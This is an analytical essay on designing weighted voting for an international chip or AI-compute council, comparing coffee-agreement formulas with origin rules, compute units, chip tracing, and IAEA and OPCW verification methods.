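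Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, so the chart covers roughly a tenth of the total. If American companies announce their supercomputers and Chinese companies do not, the shares are biased toward the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) also uses Epoch AI's data and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

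Epoch AI derives the second set of shares from customs records and estimates of domestic production. It published them in October 2026.

The ownership shares come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold and divides them among owners, using company accounts, analysts' reports and its own study of data centres. It puts Google's holdings at around five million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total. Of these, an estimated 3.1 to 4.5 million are Google's own chips. That range spans 1.4 million, which is more than the entire Chinese total of about a million.

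Smuggling explains part of the difference between the Chinese figures. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. At the median estimate, China's share by ownership would rise from 5% to a little over 8%. To claim those votes, the Chinese government would have to report chips that arrived in breach of American law.

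Renting also makes it harder to assign chips to a country. Suppose an American cloud company puts chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a Chinese developer. The chips are American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A body concerned with who trains powerful models would care most about use, which only the cloud company and its customer can see directly.

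The date on which chips are counted also matters. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, four million more than were running, because it assumes that a chip takes about three months to go into service. A coffee cargo that leaves in December and lands in January raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* proposes a check like comparing coffee exports with the harvest. One article counts every chip that China could have obtained. A companion article estimates the number of chips from the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Agreement between the two would be fairly good evidence, because hiding a shipment would not change how much computing power the models need.

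### Where a chip comes from

Unlike a coffee bean, which grows in one place, a chip may be designed in one country, made on a wafer in a second, and cut from the wafer and sealed in a protective package in a third. Customs services still have to assign it a single country of origin, because tariffs depend on it.

On 11 April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, the state-backed China Semiconductor Industry Association told importers to declare the country of the wafer factory as a chip's origin. According to SMM's *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025), the association cited a customs rule that a product's origin changes when the first four digits of its tariff code change. Making circuits on a blank wafer changes those digits, but packaging a chip does not, because packaged and unpackaged chips share code 8542.

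The rule comes from the regulations for non-preferential origin, as quoted in Geopolitechs' *The Impact of the Tariff War on China's Semiconductor Market*. Those regulations govern ordinary tariffs. The notice carried less authority than a customs decision because it gave an industry association's understanding of the rule.

The choice had large effects on trade. American companies that have their chips made abroad would escape China's tariffs, according to InnovationAus' *US outsourced chipmakers will escape China's tariffs*. Zhou, Wu and Gu, in the Chinese magazine *Caijing*, listed Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Intel and Micron among the companies the tariffs would hit because they make chips in the United States.

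United States customs asks where a product last underwent a substantial transformation, meaning a change that gave it a new name, character or use. In its rulings on chips, the service has generally treated assembly and packaging as such a change. The two countries can therefore assign the same chip to different places:

| Invented chip | Origin in China | Origin in the United States | Headquarters of the seller |
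|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer made in Taiwan for a Californian company, packaged in Malaysia | Taiwan | Malaysia | United States |
| Wafer made in Texas, packaged in Malaysia | United States | Malaysia | United States |
| Wafer made in China by a South Korean company, packaged in South Korea | China | South Korea | South Korea |

A council could not simply add up importers' records of origin, because those records rely on two different tests. It would have to write its own test, as the tin council did when it fixed the moment of export for each producer.

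The Chinese test would be harder for a member to exploit. A wafer factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, whereas a packaging plant is cheaper and packaging work is easier to move. If origin followed packaging, a government could gain votes by attracting plants that add little of a chip's value.

Neither test suits AI accelerators well. Manufacturers now put a processor and several stacks of memory chips in one package, and the processor may come from a Taiwanese factory and the memory from a South Korean one. The council would need another rule to decide which chip determines the package's origin, or would have to divide the credit between the countries.

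Proof of origin would also be different for chips. An agency in the producing country certifies the origin of coffee, but the Chinese association told chip importers to prepare purchase-order documents for customs, according to SMM's *Urgent Notice on Determining Origin of Semiconductor Products* (2025). These are private documents between a buyer and a seller, who can both save money if the documents name a country with a lower tariff.

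### The unit

Roasted and soluble coffee can be converted to green bean equivalent because both are made from green beans. Chips have no common raw material whose quantity would measure their importance. A council could measure chips by wafer area, value or processing performance, but each measure would leave out something that mattered to one of the members.

Wafer area is the simplest statistic. A wafer 300 mm across has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, so multiplying the number of 300 mm wafers by 2.25 puts both sizes on one scale. But measured by area, a wafer of simple chips for washing machines counts as much as an equally large wafer of the most advanced processors.

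Export value distinguishes between different chips, but prices change faster than production. Memory prices can halve in a downturn, and South Korea would then lose votes even if its factories made as many chips as before. Companies also sell chips to their own foreign subsidiaries at prices they set themselves. Under the 2022 coffee agreement, a false price would affect only half the proportional votes.

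For AI, processing performance is the most direct unit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify AI agreements, describes three ways to specify it: total calculations, calculations per second, and total processing performance, which also accounts for the precision of the calculations. According to the study, an agreement must also name the types of chip it covers. The study's own analysis covers only AI accelerators, not ordinary processors or the graphics chips in home computers. Excluding those chips would be a political decision if votes depended on it.

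*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives a definition precise enough to use as a conversion factor. One H100-equivalent is either 989 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers or a total processing performance of 15,824. For a 16-bit calculation these agree:

989 × 16 = 15,824

The two definitions can give different results for other chips. For example, a chip might do 500 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but sufficient for some AI work. Under the first definition, it equals about half an H100. Under the second, its total processing performance, calculated from the 8-bit speed, is 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, or slightly more than one H100. A government whose companies made such chips would double its figure by choosing the second definition.

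Rated speed also differs from what a chip achieves in use. Epoch AI cautions that the ratings of Huawei's chips, which have become the main source of AI computing power in China, may not reflect their performance. Chip counts are a poor substitute because chips differ in computing power. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of the accelerators it supplies to Google rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the computing power of those shipments doubled.

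Memory chips do no processing, so they would earn no votes under a performance unit, although accelerators cannot work without them. South Korea would therefore lose most of its claim to votes as a producer. The draft treaty does count memory elsewhere, since it covers a group of chips if either its processing power or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. A voting formula could also count memory, but the members would have to negotiate how much memory equals one H100.

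### Three measures in the coffee formula

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* separates three choices in weighted voting: the criterion, the number of basic votes and the majority required. This comparison keeps the coffee organisation's basic votes and two-thirds ceiling but changes the criterion. It assumes a body with only six members: Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, China, Japan and the European Union. All six are in one category of 1,000 votes, of which 30 are basic and 970 are divided according to their shares.

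Each measure uses figures of a different age and quality:

- **Sales by headquarters.** For 2022, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, put the United States at 48%, South Korea at 19%, Japan and Europe at 9% each, Taiwan at 8% and China at 7%.
- **Wafer capacity by location.** In March 2023 SEMI forecast that in 2026 China would have 25% of the world's capacity for 300 mm wafers, South Korea 23%, Taiwan 21%, Japan 12% and the Americas nearly 9%. The comparison gives the Americas' share to the United States. That leaves about 10% for Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, of which the comparison assumes 6% for the European Union.
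- **AI computing capacity by location.** The United States has 75%, China 15% and the European Union 5%, on the incomplete supercomputer figures for 2025. The comparison divides the remaining 5% equally among Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. This overstates their combined share, because other countries have some of it.

On wafer capacity, the six shares add up to 96% of the world total, so China's votes are:

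5 + 970 × (25 ÷ 96) = 258

If votes were based on computing capacity, the formula would give the United States 733 votes. The ceiling limits it to 666, which leaves 334 for the other five. Those five receive 25 basic votes in total and divide the remaining 309 in proportion to their shares.

| Member | Sales by headquarters | Wafer capacity | AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 471 | 96 | 666 |
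| South Korea | 189 | 237 | About 26 |
| Japan | 92 | 126 | About 26 |
| European Union | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Taiwan | 83 | 217 | About 26 |
| China | 73 | 258 | 190 |

The United States ranks first on sales and computing capacity but fifth on wafer capacity. China ranks first on wafer capacity, second on computing capacity and last on sales. Taiwan ranks no higher than third on any measure, although the other members depend on it for advanced chips, because none of the measures counts advanced production alone. The choice of measure changes the United States' allocation by as many as 570 votes, whereas changing coffee's conversion factors in simulations moved no exporter by more than three.

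The choice of statistic also determines which members have a veto, which requires more than 300 votes. The United States would have a veto if votes were based on sales or computing capacity. If they were based on wafer capacity, no single member would have one, but any two of China, South Korea and Taiwan could block a decision together.

The assumptions about small shares matter less. If the European Union had 7% of wafer capacity instead of 6%, it would gain about nine votes. SEMI's forecast is more than three years old, but its 2026 edition still expects China to have the largest capacity this year and next. The forecast implies a world total of about 9.6 million wafers a month, so one vote corresponds to roughly 9,500 wafers of monthly capacity. A government would find it hard to invent a production line of that size, but it could exaggerate the capacity of several real ones.

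The computing figures are far less certain. If China's share were 5% and the others' stayed the same, China's votes would fall from 190 to 108, the same as the European Union's. The United States would still have 666. Like the European Union in the coffee organisation, the United States could correct its own figure by several points without gaining or losing a vote, so the other five would have most of the reason to dispute the data.

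A four-year average would also protect less against overstated sales than it does for coffee. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year would make up about 62% of a four-year total. A government that overstated that year by 10% would raise its average by about 6%, compared with 2.5% if sales were steady.

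The ownership data described in Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* begin in 2022, but coverage is weaker that year and includes Google's own chips only from 2023. A reference period of 2022 to 2025 would therefore leave one of the largest holdings out of the American total for 2022.

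## Records that could trace individual chips

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to about 15%, partly because nobody counts individual chips. Chips should be easier to count than coffee, because each AI accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, has its own serial number and needs a building with plenty of power and cooling. The records needed for a count already exist, but different firms and governments hold them and nobody has combined them.

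| Job in the coffee system | Nearest chip record in 2026 | Who holds it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of origin | Serial number and sales record | Chipmaker, server builder, reseller | Later sales |
| Export stamp | Export licence | Exporting government | Chips that need no licence |
| Destination on Form O | End-user statement | Exporter | Proof that the buyer told the truth |
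| Customs entry in Part B | Import declaration | Importing country's customs service | Serial numbers |
| Stock return | Data-centre inventory | Operator | An outside check |

### Serial numbers and sales records

Chipmakers number their accelerators to handle warranty claims and trace faults. Nvidia's data-centre accelerators, from the H100 onward, also contain a secret key unique to each chip, for which Nvidia issues a certificate. To check that a chip is genuine, a computer can send it a random number, which the chip signs with its key, and then check the signature against the certificate. A forger could print a coffee certificate of origin, but would have to extract a chip's key to make another chip pass for it.

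*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes an international registry in which chipmakers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. It argues that a registry starting at the factories would be almost complete from the outset, because smugglers could hardly build a factory to make untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. This is a good argument about smugglers, but it doesn't cover a government whose own companies run the factory. China, for example, could leave some of Huawei's chips off the registry without building a new factory.

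Sales records are less complete than serial numbers. A chipmaker often sells to a server builder, which sells the finished machine to a distributor or a cloud company, and each firm may know only the next buyer. An owner who later resells the machine may have no duty to tell the manufacturer.

### Licences and end-user statements

An export licence is a government's permission to ship particular goods to a particular buyer. Like an export stamp, it comes from an authority and limits the quantity. But many countries can buy American accelerators without one, and a licence shows only what an exporter may ship, so a tally of licences could include chips that were never shipped. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that by late January 2026 the Trump administration had said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves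 closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that later that year Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s there.

An end-user statement is the buyer's written account of who will use the goods and where, and it has the same weakness as the destination on a coffee certificate. In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. A minister said the servers were worth about $390 million and had gone on to Malaysia, which may not have been their final destination.

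American prosecutors have brought similar cases. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, and a November 2025 indictment alleged a route through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

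A false statement of this kind causes chips to be counted under the wrong country, as a Kenyan certificate did with Ugandan coffee, but it does not change the world total.

### Singapore's invoices

In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of its $130.5 billion revenue, or 18%, to Singapore, based on customers' billing addresses. It said shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue, or under $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion of goods billed to Singapore went somewhere else.

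In February 2025 Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, gave parliament a lower figure. He said physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue and were mostly for large enterprises and the government. The two statements are compatible, though they may cover different periods.

The gap has an ordinary explanation, as multinational companies often pay all their suppliers through one regional office. In August 2025 Nvidia said that customers based in the United States accounted for over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue it had billed to Singapore in the latest quarter. A server could therefore be billed to Singapore, bought by an American customer and located in Malaysia.

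These figures are poor evidence for or against smuggling, because Nvidia can report where it shipped the goods but not where a buyer sent them afterwards. Their implication for a voting formula is clearer, because a council that worked from invoices would credit Singapore with at least nine times the trade that physically reached it.

### Malaysia's permits

In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or move in transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. It relied on a law that requires exporters to give at least 30 days' notice before shipping an unlisted item that they know or suspect will be misused.

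The permits give Malaysia its own record of chips that leave, which could help explain why China recorded six times as many servers arriving from Malaysia as Malaysia recorded leaving. Smugglers will not apply for permits, but if a server arrives in Malaysia and a year later is neither there nor listed on a permit, officials can ask about that specific machine.

Singapore's government has said it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to respect those that apply to them. A council could not assume that every transit country would check papers on behalf of the exporter's government, as importing members did for coffee under quotas.

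### What officials can see at the destination

An import declaration normally gives a tariff code, a value, a quantity and a country of origin. It does not usually list serial numbers, so the cheapest improvement would be to attach the exporter's list of numbers to the declaration.

Data-centre operators keep inventories for maintenance and accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines a more ambitious record, in which operators log the work their chips do. It rates the simpler version of this log as weak evidence, because an operator could split one large job to look like several. Votes based on capacity would avoid this problem, since they require only a list of the chips present. An inspector could pick chips from the list at random and check each one's signature.

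Location checks use the time a signal takes to travel. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance (km) ≈ 100 × reply time (milliseconds)

If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 km away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because networks add delays. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that could estimate a chip's location from reply times.

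That 500 km circle also includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Indonesia. The check can show that a chip has not gone to China, which is what American lawmakers want to know, but it cannot determine whether Singapore or Malaysia should have the vote. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that owners might falsify the location, and that advanced chips without built-in tracking are already in circulation.

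### The bills in Congress and the proposed registries

By early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act, and the last committee chairman they needed had consented, according to Eastland. Congress still had to pass the act, which it has done every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act comes closest to a tracing system. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to let officials verify whether someone has diverted the chip, but the committee's text does not require location tracking or remote shut-off. The options include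 inspections, company attestations and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A signed reply from the chip itself is much stronger evidence than an attestation, which is another end-user statement. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, but they never put this in writing and Nvidia did not confirm it.

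In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits when only random or short-notice visits would catch a dishonest owner. Rehman is right about inspections, though the Commerce Department could still choose random dates.

The AI Overwatch Act would require licences to export chips above a set power, re-export them, or transfer them within a foreign country, so more sales would leave an official record. The third bill, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking equipment. Separately, in May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information.

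None of this would produce a table of members' holdings. The bills cover American technology going abroad, so they would not count the chips in American data centres, which hold most of the world's total, or those Chinese firms make for use at home.

The registry proposals go further, but they are research papers, not government policy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database of each chip's serial number, owners, declared use and transfers, with third-party audits of large sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) would have governments declare the number, specification and location of every advanced chip to an international body, and confine data-centre chips to factories, data centres, stores and disposal sites, apart from limited time in transit. For a council, that restriction would be as useful as the list,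 because any data-centre chip found elsewhere would be a breach.

### How the IAEA matches nuclear shipments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, collects reports on a transfer from both the sender and the receiver and compares them. Its staff call this transit matching.

According to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), the agency receives about 900,000 reports of nuclear transactions a year, about 500,000 of them on transfers. Its software matched about 95% of domestic transfers but only about 25% of foreign ones without help. Staff had to examine the rest, so the final match rate for foreign transfers is higher.

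Most of the causes are clerical. A receiver may reweigh the material and report its own figure, or give the batch a new name. Facilities use different codes for the same material. States with nuclear weapons report some transfers voluntarily, so one side may send a report when the other does not. Officials at a 2016 workshop also discussed what an exporter should do if a ship breaks down and returns with cargo already reported as shipped.

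*Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) modelled a further difficulty, which is that shipments can be split into several batches or combined into one on arrival. The same would be true of servers, since a buyer can split a rack among three sites.

The officials at the workshop recommended that receivers first repeat the shipper's batch name and quantities, then submit any correction. This separates the question of whether two documents describe the same cargo from whether the cargo was complete, though it may seem to invite copying. *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names* notes that receivers do not always repeat the shipper's batch name and need not report the container's number. A chip body could avoid much of this trouble by requiring both sides to report serial numbers from the start.

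Every quarter the IAEA tells governments which imports remain unmatched, and twice a year it sends a wider statement. Gilligan and colleagues urge governments not to let cases stay open for "months, years, or even decades", which suggests that some cases do stay open that long.

### How the chemical weapons body compares declarations

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares yearly totals instead of single shipments. Members declare how much of each listed chemical they sent to, or received from, every other member. A transfer discrepancy arises when the sender's and receiver's figures differ by more than a threshold, which ranges from 1 kg for the most sensitive chemicals to 30 tonnes for the most widely traded.

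| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | With discrepancies | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% |

The 2019 figures come from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), which found similar rates in earlier years. The other figures come from OPCW (2024) and OPCW (2025). The discrepancies for 2023 involved 89 countries. These rates are not directly comparable with the IAEA's, because the IAEA pairs batches while the OPCW subtracts annual totals.

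OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the usual causes:

- An official types the wrong number, enters litres for kilograms, or reads "1,500" as one and a half.
- One side names the wrong chemical.
- One side counts the whole weight of a mixture and the other only the listed ingredient.
- A cargo leaves in December and arrives in January.
- The two countries have different thresholds for what companies must report.
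- The exporter names a transit country as the buyer, or the goods pass through a free port whose government does not know of them.

In one invented example in the guidance, a country declares 58 tonnes of a mixture, and the buyer declares its two ingredients separately, at 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The total weights match, but the comparison still produces three discrepancies. The same problem would arise with chips if an exporter declared servers and the importer declared the accelerators inside them.

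To settle a case, the organisation writes to both governments. They reply on a standard form, either giving the cause and any new figure or stating that they rechecked their data and found no error. The discrepancy rate has hardly moved since 2019, so the letters may explain old discrepancies without preventing new ones. The rate might fall if governments were penalised for unresolved discrepancies, as coffee exporters once lost their stamps when their papers were late.

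### A minimal procedure

Assuming that votes depend on the computing power located in each member, a chip council could use the two-ended check from these systems and from the coffee agreements.

1. **Issue.** When a chip passes its final test, the maker records its number, model and rated performance. An agency of the responsible member signs the entry, and signs a certificate listing the chips in each consignment and their destination.
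2. **Countersignature at import.** Within 30 days of arrival, the importing member's agency confirms the numbers on the exporter's list and marks any that are missing.
3. **Tally.** On 31 December the secretariat credits each chip to the member that last confirmed it, converts the total into H100-equivalents and publishes one figure per member. Every chip must have given a fresh signature during the year, or its entry lapses.
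4. **Challenge.** For 60 days any member may question a figure. The secretariat then picks numbers at random from the list and asks to see those chips at short notice.
5. **Correction.** The member amends its entries, and the old ones stay on file. If the case is still open when the council distributes votes, the undisputed part of the figure counts. The secretariat recalculates votes and contributions if the result later moves a whole vote.

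The last rule fills a gap in the coffee organisation's 2022 procedure, which does not settle which figure applies during a dispute.

Suppose a builder sends Malaysia 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each. The certificate lists 8,000 chips, but ten servers stay in Singapore for repair. Malaysia confirms 7,920 chips and marks 80 as missing, and Singapore confirms those 80 if they remain there. If each chip is rated at 2.5 H100-equivalents, an invented figure, Malaysia gains 19,800 H100-equivalents. With about 20 million H100-equivalents in the world and 970 votes to distribute, one vote corresponds to about 20,600, so even the full consignment would add slightly less than one vote.

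The workload seems manageable. If makers sold five million accelerators a year, eight to a server, the secretariat would have 625,000 servers to match, somewhat more than the IAEA's 500,000 transfers. If software matched 25% of them, the IAEA's rate for foreign transfers, staff would have to examine about 470,000. If it matched 95%, they would have to examine about 31,000. Whether the office needed dozens of clerks or hundreds would depend on the quality of the serial numbers.

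The first step is politically awkward because most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which might not be a member. The council could have the member where the chip's designer is headquartered issue the certificates, but then the United States would certify most of the world's accelerators, and its rivals would have to trust an American list.

### Company secrets

A full registry would show how many chips Google or ByteDance had bought and where it kept them. The secretariat does not need this information to match an exporter's report with an importer's. The maker could give each chip a random code and combine it with the serial number to compute a fingerprint, a string that cannot be turned back into the serial number. The exporter and importer would report only the fingerprints. Without the random code, a rival could compute the fingerprint of every possible serial number and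 compare the results with the reported ones.

The matching would still disclose the holdings of anyone who owns a country's only large data centre, because the country's total is published. A country's export figure can reveal the output of its only soluble coffee factory in the same way. The council could publish votes without the underlying figures, but then members could not check each other's totals.

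Frazar and colleagues dealt with a similar difficulty by separating data visible to all participants from data visible only to the IAEA and particular governments. The OPCW's form identifies each discrepancy by a code, so that an ordinary email need not name the other country.

The signatures also raise fears of back doors. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. A government with such fears could refuse to let chips respond to computers abroad, and inspectors would then have to collect signatures on site.

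### Chips that never cross a border

The accelerators in American data centres have usually come from Asia, so the exporting side also has a record of them. A Huawei accelerator made and installed in China has no record in a second country. The IAEA's high success rate in matching reports of domestic transfers doesn't solve this problem, because both reports come from the same country and a match shows only that the country's records are consistent.

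*Management of Accountable Nuclear Material*, by Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree, describes the United States' national ledger for nuclear material. Holders report their stocks and transactions, and the system processes more than half a million records a year. Analysts run automatic checks, contact sites about errors, and periodically compare each site's books with its physical stock. A national chip ledger could work the same way, but other members would want foreign inspectors to witness some stock counts.

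They could also compare the ledger with an estimate of how many chips the factories could have made, as one can compare coffee exports with the harvest. The estimate would depend on the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work), which manufacturers keep secret. The comparison would expose a country that declared only half its chips, but probably not one that left out a tenth.

### Resold and retired chips

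A chip's first sale is the easiest to trace. The US Government Accountability Office's 2011 report *Nuclear Nonproliferation* found that American agencies had no full, current inventory of American nuclear material abroad. In 1993 they could verify the location of only 1,160 kg of an estimated 17,500 kg of highly enriched uranium. Agreements with partner countries generally required them to supply inventories on request, but the agencies had not systematically asked. If governments lost track of bomb-grade uranium after export, they are unlikely to keep track of second-hand servers without a routine that requires them to ask where the servers are every year.

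Under the sketched rules, a chip counts toward the seller's country until the buyer's country confirms it. The buyer's government has reason to confirm quickly because it gains the votes, while the seller's government has no reason to hurry. If two members claim the same chip number, the conflict is visible at once, whereas comparing national totals would not reveal it. A smuggled chip is harder to trace because nobody in the destination country will claim it. It keeps counting toward the transit country until its yearly signature is missed.

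The same yearly signature removes chips that have failed or been scrapped, which a member would otherwise have little reason to report. Even if these chips were counted, the error would be small. If the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up about 1/2.5⁴, or 2.6%, of all the computing power ever sold. That share would be larger if growth slowed.

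### Who gains from a false count

A member that wants more votes could list chips it does not have. Random sampling is a good way to detect this. If a tenth of the chips on a list do not exist, a sample of 30 has a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%, chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, inspectors need to sample about 300 for similar confidence. The sample does not need to grow with the list, so a country with two million chips is no harder to test than one with 100,000.

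Under-reporting is harder to catch, because checking a sample of listed chips cannot reveal chips missing from the list. Several governments would have a motive to under-report. A member at the two-thirds ceiling, as the United States might be, would lose nothing by leaving chips out, and would save money if contributions were based on computing power.

China could claim about 32 votes for the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate, but only by handing over serial numbers that American investigators could trace to the resellers. It would probably forgo the votes. The secretariat would see many lapsed entries in the countries the chips had passed through, so it could estimate how many had been smuggled but could not assign them to a country.

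Governments would also want to exempt military and intelligence computers, just as states with nuclear weapons keep their military material outside IAEA inspections. The exemption would be more valuable for chips than for nuclear material, because the same accelerator can be used in a weapons laboratory one month and a commercial cloud the next. A member could move machines onto the civilian list shortly before the December count and take them off in January. Counting on a random date or averaging over the year would make this harder.
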